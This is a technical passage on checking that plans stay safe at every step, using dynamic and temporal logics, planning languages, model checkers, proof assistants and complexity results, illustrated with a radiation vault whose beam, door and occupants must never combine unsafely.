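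Plans normally end, but standard LTL describes infinite runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents built from language models, therefore defines plan safety with a version of LTL for finite traces. The last state of a finite trace has no next state, so "φ holds in the next state" could be either true or false there. Beckert and Bruns use two operators, a weak "next" that is true at the last state and a strong "next" that is false there, just as [a]φ is true and ⟨a⟩φ is false where a is impossible.

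### "Always" constraints in a planning language

Planners have had similar constraints since PDDL3, a later version of PDDL. For the vault, the constraint could be:

```
(:constraints
  (always (not (and (beam-on)
                    (or (door-open) (person-inside))))))
```

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for a robot that stacks blocks, with the rule that no block is ever on top of a fragile one. This constraint has to hold along the whole trajectory, while the goal has to hold only in the last state. In the vault example, a constraint of this form rules out "open; enter" from 100, as Rosenschein's check did.

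For a list of actions with one outcome each, "always" and S give the same result, as long as every step is possible. Such a list has no tests or loops and produces a single trajectory. But a plan such as "press the switch, then open the door only if the beam is off" can produce several trajectories, and S covers all of them, as a safety claim must.

In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) count a sequence of steps as a violation only if it breaks the safety rule and achieves the planner's goal, and no shorter selection of its steps would achieve that goal. In their microwave oven example, starting the oven too early leads to an error. A search for any run that breaks the rule returns the single step "start oven". A planner with the goal of heating food would never produce that plan, because it doesn't reach the goal, and would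 return "close door, start oven" instead. They argue that without this restriction, designers may constrain the model needlessly to remove violations that could never occur.

Considering only plans that reach a goal is reasonable when a sound planner produces the plans and the model is accurate. It is the wrong filter for plans that come from another source or can fail halfway. "Open; leave; close" reaches no goal from the empty vault, so it would not count, even though the crew carries out the first step and ends up standing in front of an open door with the beam on.

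### What counts as one step

All of these methods check the states between actions. Whatever happens inside a single action is invisible to them.

Suppose the vault has one button, release, that opens the door and switches off the beam. An author might write it as a single action with the effect law [release](d ∧ ¬b). This action leads straight from 100 to 010, so S(release) is true. But if the door motor starts before the beam goes off, the vault passes through 110 on the way. Writing the button as "open; off" would make S false. Both versions describe the same hardware and have the same pairs of start and end states, but whether the button counts as safe depends on which version the author chose. The same issue arises with the door at the LHC that dumps the beam when somebody opens it.

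Steps can also be too small. DL-PA assignments change one proposition at a time, so a translation of release might be d←⊤; b←⊥. If the hardware cuts the beam before the door moves, the state 110 between the assignments exists only in the translation, and applying S to the assignments gives a false report of exposure. To avoid this, either S has to treat the translated action as one step, or the author has to put the assignments in their physical order.

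Beckert and Bruns let the user decide which states are observable. In their programs, only assignments to *global* variables, not *local* ones, create new observable states. Part of the reason is that each observable state needs its own proof that the rule holds there. In a safety proof, somebody therefore has to justify each state they leave out.

Beckert and Mostowski (2003) study "strong" invariants, which must hold throughout a smart-card program's run because somebody may pull the card out of the reader at any moment. They make a justified exception during transactions, because the card's system restores the earlier data if power is lost partway through. A radiation dose can't be undone this way, so a person who stood beside the beam for two seconds has received it whatever state the vault is in afterwards.

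The step size also determines where other people can interfere. Let one crew carry out "off; open; close" from 100 while another carries out the single step "on". Each plan is safe throughout by itself. Carried out together, they can run in four orders, depending on when "on" happens, and two of these lead to exposure:

- on; off; open; close: safe
- off; on; open; close: exposure after "open"
- off; open; on; close: exposure after "on"
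- off; open; close; on: safe

PDL can list the four orders as a choice, and S of that choice is false at 100. Harel and Singerman extend their logic with an operator for such interleaving, which makes the list unnecessary. But if the model has a single action, "service", for the first crew's work, only two orders remain, and both are safe.

An author who wants to merge several steps into one has to know that the rule holds at every moment in between and that nobody else can act during that time. If this is doubtful, the author can cautiously count the door as open from the moment it starts to move until it is completely shut again, and the beam as on until an instrument confirms that it is off. Splitting actions into smaller steps doesn't help with quantities that change continuously, such as the position of a moving robot arm, because any finite list of steps leaves gaps.

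## How software checks the proof

Hand proofs can contain errors, such as the faulty invariant in Beckert and Schlager's worked example, and regressing a formula through fifty steps on paper is slow. Software can step through the plan, label the states of a transition model, or derive the safety claim from the rules.

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out if the plan is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
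| stepping forward | plan, action definitions, possible starting states | the first step that breaks the rule |
| model checking | transition model, formula | an execution that breaks the rule |
| deduction | action laws, domain rules, formula | a model that obeys the rules but contains such an execution |

### Stepping through the plan

The software starts in a known state and checks that the first action is possible there. It then computes the next state, tests the safety rule there, and moves on to the next action. The reordered plan "open; off; enter; leave; close; on" starts in state 100, where the rule ¬e holds and open is possible. Open leads to state 110, where e is true, so the check stops and returns step 1.

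Plan validators work this way, but they usually test conditions other than the safety rule. According to Hill and colleagues, the validator for PDDL plans checks that each action's precondition holds, that the plan terminates and that it reaches its goal. The reordered plan passes all three checks if the goal is an empty vault with the beam on. To test the safety rule with the same tool, we can validate each beginning of the plan, from the empty plan through "open", "open; off" and so on up to the full plan, with ¬e as the goal. This takes seven runs, one for each part of S. The run for "open" fails.

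If the start is uncertain or an action has several possible outcomes, the software must track a set of states. With the worn latch, the original plan reaches {010} after "leave". Then "close" leads to {000, 010}, and "on" leads to {100, 110}. The software rejects the plan if any state in the set is exposed. Each action must also be possible in every state of the set, or some executions will get stuck.

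At a test, the software keeps only the states where the condition is true. At a choice, it merges the sets of states from the branches. For a loop, it repeats the loop's steps until no new states appear. The result covers only the starting states the software was given.

### Labelling the states of a model

A model checker takes the whole transition model and a formula. It labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest parts. For example, it follows every arrow for open from state 100 and adds the label [open]¬e to 100 if all of them lead to states labeled ¬e.

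These are the labels for the first two steps of the reordered plan:

| Part of the formula | States with this label |
|---|---|
| e | 110, 101, 111 |
| ¬e | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100 |
| [open]¬e | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| [off]¬e | all eight |
| [open][off]¬e | all eight |

The formula S for "open; off" requires ¬e, [open]¬e and [open][off]¬e, so it is true only in the four states with the beam off. State 100 lacks the label [open]¬e because its arrow for open leads to 110, where e is true. The model checker returns this step as a *counterexample*, and the remaining four steps of the plan can't undo the violation. The same labels show whether the claim holds for each of the other seven starting states.

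A single execution can't show that a diamond formula is false. For example, ⟨α⟩⊤ is false only when every attempt to carry out α gets stuck.

A model checker has to label states repeatedly to handle a loop. *Propositional Dynamic Logic has Craig Interpolation* (Borzechowski, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) describes [α\*]φ as the largest solution of the equation x ↔ (φ ∧ [α]x). To find this solution, the checker can start with all the states where φ holds and keep deleting those from which a pass of α can lead outside the set. For the camera inspection, it starts with the five unexposed states and deletes 001, 010 and 011, leaving 000 and 100, the states that satisfy the invariant found by regression.

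### Deriving the claim from the rules

Deduction doesn't need a list of states, so it suits rules that leave something open, such as whether the latch works. In a *tableau* proof, the software assumes that the claim is false and tries to construct a model in which it fails. For [off; open]¬e, the attempt runs as follows:

1. Suppose the claim is false in some state x. Then off leads from x to a state y, and open leads from y to a state z where e is true.
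2. The effect law [off]¬b makes b false in y.
3. The frame law ¬b → [open]¬b makes b false in z.
4. But e is true in z only if b is true there, which is a contradiction.

There was no other way to build a counterexample, so the claim holds in every vault that obeys the rules. Trying to build a counterexample to [open]¬e at 100 produces no contradiction. Open makes d true and the frame laws keep b true, and the finished tableau describes a vault with an arrow from 100 to 110.

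Loops could keep a tableau going forever. Suppose we assume that some number of inspection rounds from state 100 ends in exposure. Nobody is exposed at 100, so there must be another round. That round leads to 000 or back to 100, and the assumption still requires another. The search is now repeating earlier formulas without getting any closer to an exposed state. Since α\* allows only finitely many passes, the software can reject this attempt.

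A repetition may be a harmless cycle in a model rather than a contradiction. Borzechowski and colleagues' tableau system therefore marks certain formulas to distinguish the repetitions that show an attempt to build a model has failed. They prove the system sound and complete, and provide an implementation in the programming language Haskell.

Software can also remove the boxes before it searches. Regression turns the safety claim into *verification conditions*, which are formulas without boxes, and an automated solver looks for truth values that make one of them false. For the reordered plan, the condition is

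(b ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬p) → ¬b

The solver returns "b true, d false, p false", which is state 100. For the original order, the right-hand side is ¬e, and no truth values make the formula false. A loop has three conditions to check, which are the two from the proof of S(ρ\*) and the condition that the starting condition implies the invariant.

### A vacuum cleaner with beliefs and goals

SimpleAPL is a small programming language for software agents. A SimpleAPL program lists the agent's beliefs, its goals, and which plan to adopt in which situation. In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues translate such programs into PDL and pass them to existing theorem provers. They chose theorem proving because they knew of no model checker for PDL at the time.

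Their example is a vacuum cleaner with two rooms to clean and a battery that lasts for one room. It has three rules:

- If room 1 is on the list of goals and the battery is charged, go to room 1 and clean it.
- If room 2 is on the list of goals and the battery is charged, go to room 2 and clean it.
- If the battery is flat, go to room 2 and charge it.

In PDL each rule becomes a test followed by a plan, and the program vac is the choice among the three rules. The agent starts in room 1 with a charged battery and both rooms to clean. It may clean room 1, recharge and clean room 2, or start with room 2, recharge and clean room 1. Either way, three rounds are enough. The provers confirm both ⟨vac³⟩(both rooms clean) and [vac³](both rooms clean), where vac³ means three rounds of vac.

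Alechina and colleagues call the box formula a safety property, but it means that the agent is guaranteed to achieve its goal. It covers only the end of the third round. *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs* (Alechina, 2012) lists properties that hold along a whole path as one of the complications of this approach.

Another of their proofs is closer to what a safety claim needs. It shows that after one or more rounds, the agent either believes that room 1 is clean or still has the goal of cleaning it. The researchers first used a prover called MSPASS to show that a single round preserves this condition. They then gave that result as a lemma to a second prover, PDL-TABLEAU, which extended it to any number of rounds. The proof uses the loop rule with an invariant that people supplied.

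People also wrote the input for the provers by hand. A simple automatic translation would need 64 frame formulas for each action in this small example, one for each combination of beliefs and goals. Alechina and colleagues note that this more or less turns deduction back into model checking, and they suggest using the shorter encodings of frame laws instead. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the rooms are always correct and that its actions always succeed. In the vault, the worn latch and the faulty sensor violate those assumptions.

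### Proofs that another program can recheck

A validator, model checker or theorem prover can contain errors too. One precaution is to have the complicated program write out its proof, so that a simpler program can check each line. Anyone relying on the plan then has to trust only the simpler program and the translation of the problem into logic.

Hill and colleagues built such a system for PDDL plans. They use a *resource logic*, in which an action's description mentions only the facts that the action needs or changes. A *frame rule* carries the other facts over unchanged. They give an example to explain why this rule applies only to single actions. Suppose one action clears block b and the next action's description doesn't mention b. The summary of the two-step plan doesn't mention b either, so a frame rule for whole plans could carry over the old fact that b was not clear, even though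 b is now clear.

The logic has been proved sound in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. This means that if a plan is proved in the logic to lead from condition P to condition Q, carrying it out in any world that satisfies P produces one that satisfies Q. For each new plan, a script translates the PDDL files into Agda and writes a proof, which Agda then checks. Agda rejects faulty proofs, but if the script mistranslates an action, Agda can accept a correct proof about an action that differs from the one in the PDDL files.

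In their tests on plans of 9 to 24 actions, the script wrote each proof in less than a tenth of a second, while Agda took between 10 and 42 seconds to check it. They attribute the difference to the script. Its proof for a plan of 24 actions applied the frame rule 838 times and all other rules a total of 49 times, because the script carried over each unchanged fact separately.

The checker also exposed an ambiguity in PDDL. If a car "moves" from the museum to the museum, the action both deletes and adds the fact that the car is there. In some planners the car is then at the museum, and in others it isn't. Agda rejects the proof because the resulting state contradicts itself. The vault action that resets the door by closing and reopening it would fail for the same reason.

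Like a goal check, this system can miss a safety violation partway through a plan. Its plans are sequences without choices or loops, and its proofs only connect the start to the end, so it can certify the reordered maintenance plan. Checking each initial part of the plan separately works here too. Conditions in this logic are lists of facts, each true or false, and can't contain "or", so for each part someone has to prove either "beam off" or "door shut and vault empty". Neither is provable after "open" from state 100.

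*LeanPlan* (2026) verifies the planner's search rather than each plan. It uses Lean, a language that, like Agda, both runs programs and checks proofs. One theorem shows that any plan the search returns can run from the initial state to a goal. The software also prints the axioms its theorems depend on and permits only three standard ones. This audit is useful because a proof checker will accept a proof whose author has added the conclusion as an axiom.

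This kind of checking has also helped the theory of PDL. Craig interpolation means that whenever φ → ψ is valid, there is a formula θ, using only symbols that φ and ψ share, such that φ → θ and θ → ψ are both valid. Suppose an electrician knows that the mains are off and that the beam needs mains power, and the access team needs to know that the beam isn't on while the door is open. Their formulas share only the symbol b, and the interpolant is ¬b. The access team can use ¬b in its proof without knowing anything about the mains.

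Logicians were unsure for decades whether PDL always has such formulas. Researchers claimed proofs in 1981, 1988 and 2002. The 1981 proof has a gap that nobody has closed, other logicians dismissed the 1988 thesis as impossible to verify, and the 2002 proof's author withdrew it in 2004. Manfred Borzechowski, who wrote the 1988 thesis, also co-wrote the 2025 proof, which builds on his old ideas and comes with a formal verification in Lean.

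### One plan, or every plan the domain allows

A plan has to be checked again whenever somebody changes it. The alternative is to check the *domain model*, the action definitions from which a planner builds its plans. In the vault, the strictest version of this check is [any\*]¬e, where "any" is again the choice among all six actions. The three interlocks make this formula true in every unexposed state.

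Shrinah and Eder ask for less, since they count only violations by plans that reach the goal. With φ for the safety rule and g for the goal, they give a model checker the LTL formula

¬(F¬φ ∧ Fg)

which means that no run both breaks the rule at some point and reaches the goal at some point. They also make every action impossible once g is true, because a planner stops there. In PDL, with γ for the guarded step "¬g?; any", the requirement for the vault is

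[γ\*](e → ¬⟨γ\*⟩g)

If the vault can reach an exposed state before or at the goal, the model is unsafe unless the goal is unreachable from that state. Suppose the goal is to have a technician inside with the beam off. The vault without interlocks fails this test at state 100, because the plan "open; off; enter" reaches the goal from there but passes through 110, which is an exposed state.

Shrinah and Eder tested their method on a planning problem about divers who photograph an underwater cave. The safety rule is that no diver ends up away from the entrance without a full oxygen tank. The Spin model checker gave these results:

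| Goal in the check | Actions blocked after the goal? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | the diver swims in with one tank and can't return |
| photograph | no | the diver takes the photograph and can't return |
| photograph and return | no | the diver does both, then goes back in and runs out of oxygen |
| photograph and return | yes | no counterexample |

The second row shows why the goal must be complete. If it omits the return, a planner can achieve the goal by stranding the diver. The last row also depends on a correct translation of the domain model into Spin's input language. Shrinah and Eder left verifying that translation to later work.

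The formal definition of a counterexample excludes plans with unnecessary steps, but the formula given to the model checker does not. For example, in state 100 with the goal "beam off", the checker finds "open; off", which exposes somebody before reaching the goal, although "off" alone would have been enough. The check is therefore stricter than the definition. If it finds no counterexample, the result covers every plan in the model that reaches the goal, which is useful when a planner may include unnecessary steps.

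A planner can perform the same check if it accepts constraints on the whole trajectory. We give it the usual goal and require it to break the rule on the way:

```
(:constraints
  (sometime (and (beam-on)
                 (or (door-open) (person-inside)))))
```

If the planner finds a plan, that plan is an unsafe way to reach the goal. If it searches every possibility and finds none, the domain model is safe for this goal and this starting state, but a different goal needs a separate check.

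The "safe" verdict now depends on the planner finding no plan, which is harder to certify than a plan. Anyone can check a plan by stepping through it, but a search could also come up empty because of an error. When the search in *LeanPlan* runs out of options, it reports only that it found no plan, not that none exists. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses verified confirmation that no plan exists, for problems that involve time.

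### Which tools to use

When a plan is a list of actions, the starting state is known and each action has only one outcome, simulating the plan one action at a time is enough to check it. A PDDL validator can do this if we run it on every initial segment of the plan. When a plan contains choices, loops or unreliable equipment, a model checker such as Spin is the practical option, provided that the action definitions specify every possible outcome.

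Rules that leave outcomes open require a PDL prover. MSPASS and PDL-TABLEAU were used for SimpleAPL, and Borzechowski and colleagues' Haskell program is a more recent option. Someone still has to write S(α) and the domain rules as PDL formulas.

None of these tools takes a PDDL domain, a plan with loops and a safety rule, and returns a machine-checked proof that the rule holds at every step. The closest is the system Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) built in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*. It is for *generalized plans*, which are programs that solve every problem of a certain kind. In one of their domains, a man walks a one-way path to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts with spanners that each work only once. The generalized plan is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut, however many nuts there are.

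The software translates the PDDL domain into Lean. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, writes the plan as a Lean program, along with a proof that the plan works. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every Lean proof, then checks this one, so the user doesn't have to trust the language model's reasoning. This method produced a plan with a valid proof in 12 of 13 standard domains. Earlier systems tested such plans on examples, and people had to work out by hand whether the plans would always succeed.

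The theorem covers every problem that satisfies the stated constraints. For each one, every action is possible when its turn comes, and the final state satisfies the goal. A safety proof would also have to show that the rule holds in every state the plan passes through. Lean can express this condition, but the published theorem doesn't include it. Somebody also has to write the constraints, and if they contradict each other, any plan becomes provable, as with the vault's domain rules.

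## Where the cost grows too fast

A plan takes the least computation to check when it is a fixed list of actions, each with one outcome, and the starting state is known. The software updates the state once per step and tests the safety rule on every state, including the first, so 50 steps take 50 updates and 51 tests, and 100 steps take about twice as long. A facility with 30 propositions is barely harder to check than the vault, because the software stores only one row of 30 truth values at a time.

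Many plans have uncertain starting conditions, choices, loops or several people working at once. Each of these can make the number of cases grow exponentially, though how much that slows a check depends on the checking procedure.

### One difficulty at a time

Each new proposition doubles the number of states. The vault has eight states, and a facility with 30 propositions has 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Stepping through a list of actions visits only a few of these states, but a model checker that labels every state has to visit them all.

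If the starting truth values of ten propositions are unknown, there are 1,024 possible starting states. Some runs from different starting states may soon reach the same state, because an action removes uncertainty when it has the same result whatever was true before. If the vault could start in any of its eight states, "off" leaves four possibilities, and "open" then leaves two, 010 and 011.

Twenty choices in a row, each between two actions, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 branches. Software that follows each branch separately has to follow all of them. In the vault, software that merges identical states has at most 168 combinations of point and state to track, because the plan has 21 points (before, between and after the choices) with at most eight states at each. In a facility with 30 propositions, merging may not help, because every branch can lead to a different state.

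Two ten-step plans carried out in parallel can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a third ten-step plan raises the number to about 5.55 trillion. Merging helps here too if there are few propositions. Each of two crews can be at one of 11 points in its plan, so there are 121 pairs of positions and, in the vault, at most 968 combinations of positions and states.

Planning languages add to the count by giving actions parameters. Let carry(x, y, z) mean "carry x from y to z". With 50 objects, this one action has 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 instances. The proposition "x is at y" has 2,500 instances, so the number of states is 2²⁵⁰⁰, which has 753 digits. Declaring that five of the objects are tools and 45 are rooms cuts the action to 10,125 instances and the proposition to 225. This one-line declaration still leaves 2²²⁵ states.

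A loop that is short to write can also run for a very long time. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) illustrates this with a binary counter. A counter with n propositions for its digits takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps to go from all zeros to all ones. Suppose the vault's door controller counts openings with 20 such propositions, and a programming error releases the interlock when all 20 are true. The interlock works until the 1,048,575th opening, after which somebody can open the door while the beam is on.

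### How hard each question is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory they need in the worst case, relative to the size of the input. Questions about plans that sound alike can have very different inputs and costs:

| Question | Input | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Is a PDL formula true in this model? | every state and arrow, and the formula | linear time |
| Does this list of actions succeed from every possible start? | action descriptions, the list, a description of the starts | co-NP-complete |
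| Is a DL-PA formula true in this state? | one state and the formula | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a safety claim follow from the rules in PDL? | the rules and the claim | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does it follow if plans may also contain intersections? | the rules and the claim | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| Does any list of this many actions succeed from every possible start? | action descriptions, a description of the starts, the goal, the number of actions in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |

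"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial in the size of the input, and EXPTIME allows exponential time. 2-EXPTIME allows the exponent to be exponential too. NEXPTIME allows exponential time on a hypothetical machine that can guess correctly.

*A Lower Complexity Bound for Propositional Dynamic Logic with Intersection* (Lange, 2004) gives the results for model checking and for proofs in PDL. The result for proofs is about *satisfiability*, whether a formula is true in some state of some model. A claim follows from the rules exactly when "the rules hold and the claim is false" is unsatisfiable, so proofs from rules have the same worst case. Every algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs. But the vault's proofs took only a few lines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an algorithm by De Giacomo and Massacci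 that is faster in practice, although its worst case is still exponential.

Some extensions of PDL do not increase its complexity. Lange notes in *Satisfiability and Completeness of Converse-PDL Replayed* that both results stay the same if programs can run backwards. De Giacomo and Lenzerini used such reversed actions in their frame laws.

Intersection is different. The program α ∩ β leads from x to y if both α and β do, so ⟨α ∩ β⟩⊤ means that two plans can end in the same state. Every satisfiable PDL formula has a model of at most exponential size, which limits how far a search has to go. With intersection there may be no finite model at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example:

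[π\*](⟨π⟩⊤ ∧ [π⁺ ∩ ⊤?]⊥)

Here π⁺ means one or more repetitions of π. The formula requires that π can always run again but never returns to a state it has already left, so every model of the formula is infinite. Lange proved that satisfiability with intersection needs at least exponential memory in the worst case. He and Carsten Lutz later raised the lower bound to double exponential time, which matches an upper bound from 1984. If every basic action must have a single outcome, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every formula, even though such actions are normally simpler. None of the vault's safety claims needs intersection.

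### Checking a plan and finding one

Eiter and colleagues call a plan *secure* if it can run from every permitted starting state and reaches the goal however its actions turn out. Checking whether a given list of actions is secure is co-NP-complete. If the list isn't secure, one starting state and one run are enough to show it. Software can check this evidence quickly, but no known method always finds it quickly. The problem is co-NP-complete even if every action has a single outcome, so an uncertain start is enough to make it hard. A run that breaks a safety rule partway is equally short evidence, so checking safety at every step does not move the problem into a harder class.

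This assumes that software can quickly check whether an action has any permitted result in a given state. Domain rules can make that check hard, for example if they restrict which combinations of valve settings can occur. Showing that a plan gets stuck then requires showing that no permitted next state exists, which moves the problem up to the next level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of problem classes that most researchers believe get steadily harder.

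Eiter and colleagues found that searching for a secure plan is much harder than checking one. The input gives the number of steps in binary, so a short input can specify a very long plan. There may be a huge number of candidates, each exponentially long in the size of the input. With this kind of input, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm that solves it takes exponential time on some inputs.

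### Models written as programs

In DL-PA, the basic actions are assignments to propositions, so nobody has to list the transitions. *Tableaux for Dynamic Logic of Propositional Assignments* (2014) explains that a PDL model is a transition system, while a DL-PA model is just a set of true propositions.

For several years, published results on the complexity of checking DL-PA formulas conflicted. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, in *Dynamic logic of propositional assignments*, claimed that the problem was EXPTIME-complete. Their argument encoded a game in which two players take turns changing their own propositions. One of the researchers noticed that a similar argument would apply to a model-checking problem known to be in PSPACE. They tried a game with three propositions in the model checker NuSMV and found that the encoding gave the wrong winner. Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues (2014), in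 *DL-PA and DCL-PC*, corrected the result to PSPACE-complete, both for checking a formula in a given state and for satisfiability. They add that the correction matters only if PSPACE and EXPTIME are different classes, which nobody has proved.

Adding an operator for running programs in parallel doesn't change DL-PA's complexity class, according to *Resource separation in dynamic logic of propositional assignments* (2021). The proof translates parallel programs into ordinary ones that are only polynomially larger.

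Loop-free formulas can be easier to check, depending on how deeply their boxes and diamonds nest. In *A Computational Perspective on Fragments of the Dynamic Logic of Propositional Assignments*, Saffidine (2021) assigns depth 0 to plans with a single outcome. Checking one from a known start takes polynomial time, and checking it from every start is in co-NP, which fits Eiter and colleagues' result. Each further level of nesting moves the problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy. For example, [off ∪ skip]¬e has depth 1. A claim about how a crew can respond to a faulty switch, [off ∪ skip]⟨open ∪ call⟩¬e, has depth 2 because each result must have a good response.

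### Linear in the size of what?

Model checking PDL takes time linear in the size of the model, while model checking DL-PA is PSPACE-complete. Writing out the model doesn't necessarily speed up a DL-PA check, because each added proposition doubles the number of states. Thirty propositions and a few dozen assignments fit on a page, but the transition model has over a billion states, and each action that is always possible and has a single outcome adds over a billion arrows. A procedure that is linear in the size of the model is therefore exponential in the length of the description.

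The same contrast appears in Charrier and Schwarzentruber's work on dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how agents' knowledge changes. They use DL-PA programs to describe its models and give examples in which the description is exponentially smaller than the model. Model checking stays in PSPACE even when the input is the smaller description.

The limit is clearest in memory use. Thirty propositions can give 2³⁰ states, and storing a one-bit label for each state takes 134 megabytes, which any laptop can hold. With 60 propositions, the same label can take about 144,000 terabytes.

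Balbiani and colleagues' algorithm avoids storing the model. Suppose it has to find out whether eight rounds of a loop can lead from state U to state V:

1. It picks a possible midpoint W.
2. It checks whether four rounds can lead from U to W, dividing those four rounds in the same way.
3. It checks whether four rounds can lead from W to V, reusing the same memory.
4. If either check fails, it tries the next midpoint.

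Checking 2²⁹ rounds over 30 propositions takes 29 halvings, and storing one midpoint for each takes only 870 bits. But each halving may require trying all 2³⁰ midpoints, and every midpoint leaves two halves to check, so in the worst case the algorithm checks 2⁸⁹⁹ single rounds. The algorithm shows that polynomial memory is enough in principle, but storing the visited states is far faster if they fit in memory.

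### How regression copies a formula

Regression can produce formulas as large as the list of states it avoids writing out. The choice axiom replaces [α∪β]φ with [α]φ ∧ [β]φ, which contains φ twice. Working backwards through three choices gives two copies of φ, then four, then eight. Twenty choices give 1,048,576 copies, one for each branch.

In the vault, the copies disappeared because they simplified. For example, [off ∪ skip]¬e became ¬e again, so pressing the switch twenty times adds nothing to the formula. But suppose a crew can open each of 20 valves or leave it shut, and the safety rule depends on how many are open. Each copy has a different set of valves open, so software that handles the copies one by one must work through over a million.

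The same problem arises in other logics that rewrite formulas step by step. *Public announcements, public assignments and the complexity of their logic* avoids exponential growth by giving parts of a formula new names. Saffidine's slides contain a simple example of how this works. Adapted to a facility with 20 beams and 20 doors, it describes an exposure at one or more of them:

(x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₂) ∨ … ∨ (x₂₀ ∧ y₂₀)

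Here xᵢ means that beam i is on, and yᵢ means that door i is open. Many solvers require a list of *clauses*, each joining simple statements with "or". Multiplying out the formula gives 2²⁰ clauses. We can instead introduce a new variable zᵢ for each pair xᵢ, yᵢ and write "at least one zᵢ is true", "zᵢ implies xᵢ" and "zᵢ implies yᵢ". This takes 41 clauses, which have a solution exactly when the original formula does.

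Saffidine gives every point in the plan its own copy of the propositions. Each choice then becomes a single formula, which is true when one of the branches leads from the state before the choice to the state after it. For 20 choices and 30 propositions, this takes 630 propositions, and the formula's length grows at most quadratically. A solver looks for values that describe a run ending in exposure, and if there are none, the claim holds. The formula is short enough to write down, but the solver may still need exponential time.

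### Assertions between steps

A person who understands the plan can often also avoid the search by writing an *assertion* between every two steps. An assertion is a condition that holds at that point whichever branches the crew has taken.

Suppose the beam is running from state 100, and the crew adjusts 20 instruments by remote control. For each instrument they can either recalibrate it or load new settings. Neither action moves the door or a person, so the assertion ¬d ∧ ¬p works at every point. For each choice we prove two formulas:

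- (¬d ∧ ¬p) → [recalibrate](¬d ∧ ¬p)
- (¬d ∧ ¬p) → [load](¬d ∧ ¬p)

That makes 40 checks, plus one that the starting state satisfies the assertion and one that the assertion implies ¬e. In general, n choices require about 2n checks, whereas following every branch would require 2ⁿ. The composition rule for Hoare triples then combines the results. Since every action here is a single step, the checks also prove that nobody is exposed at any point during the plan.

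The drawback is that someone has to find the assertion, and it must include everything that later steps depend on, or the proof will fail even if the plan is safe. Suppose the beam may come on only if exactly ten of the 20 valves are open. Once the plan has set 12 valves, there are 4,096 possible combinations of open and shut, but the assertion only has to include the number open so far, which has 13 possible values. If the rule depended on exactly which valves were open, the assertion might have to distinguish all 4,096 combinations, which would remove most of the saving.

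An invariant is the same device for loops, where the same assertion has to serve before and after every pass.

### Contracts for sub-plans

A long plan usually repeats certain routines, such as "open; enter; leave; close". A *contract* for such a sub-plan σ has a condition A that must hold before it starts and a condition B that it guarantees afterwards. For this routine, they could be:

- A: ¬b ∧ ¬p, "the beam is off and nobody is inside";
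- B: ¬b ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬p, "the beam is off, the door is shut and nobody is inside".

We prove A → [σ]B and A → S(σ), with ¬e as the safety rule, and that no step can get stuck. A plan that uses the routine a hundred times then needs only one proof of the routine's four steps and a check that A holds at each use. If an engineer changes the routine but A and B stay the same, we only have to repeat the routine's proof.

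However, proofs about later steps can use only what the contract includes. If B didn't mention the door, nobody could prove from it that switching on the beam is safe. If the facility also requires a search after every opening, the contract has to state that the routine clears the search memory. Contracts can therefore grow as more sub-plans depend on each other. They can also be stricter than necessary, such as by requiring an empty vault for a routine that is safe with people inside.

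Ordinary contracts assume that nobody else acts while the sub-plan is running, so they don't cover plans that run in parallel. For two ten-step plans, we can instead look for one condition that every step of both plans preserves. Twenty checks, one per step, then cover all 184,756 ways to interleave the steps. With the vault's three interlocks, ¬e is such a condition. Without them, the step "on" makes ¬e false when the door is open, and the engineers have to add an interlock or prove that the other crew never leaves the door open when "on" runs.

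Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) use this kind of division for systems with several software agents in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They check one agent at a time under stated assumptions about everything else, then combine the results by deduction. If two agents' assumptions about each other are wrong, the combined conclusion can be wrong even though both checks were correct.

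### Describing many states at once

A short formula can describe a large set of states. In a facility with 30 propositions, ¬d ∧ ¬p describes 268,435,456 states. A *symbolic* checker calculates with such formulas instead of listing the states. This works well when the formula is short, as it usually is when most propositions are irrelevant to the rule. If the states have little in common, the formula may be as long as the list. The length also depends on the formula's form. In the example with 20 pairs, the same condition took 20 short terms in one form and over a million clauses in another.

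*Abstraction* removes details from the model before the check. Suppose a detailed model of the vault has 30 propositions, including the wear on the latch, the lighting and the ventilation. We keep only b, d and p, which leaves eight states. If an action's result depends on a removed detail, we include every possible result. For example, "close" gets two outcomes without wear in the model. A plan that is safe in the smaller model is also safe in the detailed one, because every run of the detailed model has a counterpart in the smaller one.

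A plan that fails in the smaller model may still be safe, because the model may contain an exposure that cannot happen in the actual vault, whose latch is new. Somebody then has to restore the missing detail and check again. A model that leaves out possible results is far more dangerous than one that adds them, because it can make an unsafe plan pass.

Dennis and colleagues abstract an agent's surroundings by having the model checker try every combination of sensor inputs, so the result doesn't depend on assumptions about how the world behaves. They acknowledge that this produces a large state space. Twenty yes-or-no sensors already have 1,048,576 combinations at a single moment. They also narrow the claim from "nothing bad ever happens" to "the agent never believes that something bad happens", so the result covers only the agent's decisions, not the physical world.

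### Checking up to a bound

*Bounded checking* considers only runs up to a certain length. It finds errors well because many appear within a few steps, and a solver can search all short runs together. If it finds no errors, longer runs may still be unsafe. For example, checking the first million openings of the vault with the faulty door counter finds no problem.

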